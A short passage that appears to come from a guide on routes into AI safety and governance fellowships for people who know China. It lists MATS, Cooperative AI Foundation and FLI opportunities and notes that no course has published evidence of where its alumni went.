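Some openings abroad suit people who know China. MATS's *Safe AI Forum* page describes a role for fellows with a good understanding of Chinese AI governance and safety. A three-month research fellowship in Cape Town had a participant from China among its ten fellows but accepted only about one applicant in 100, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The Future of Life Institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowship* paid tuition and a stipend for five years, but the institute is taking no fellowship applications in autumn 2026 and has set no date for reopening.

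No published evidence shows that a course in China led anyone to any of these places. No course has released a list or count of what its alumni did next, or a comparison with people who didn't attend. Organisers may know of individual cases, and a named example would be worth publishing with the person's permission. It would show that the route exists, but not how many others tried it.
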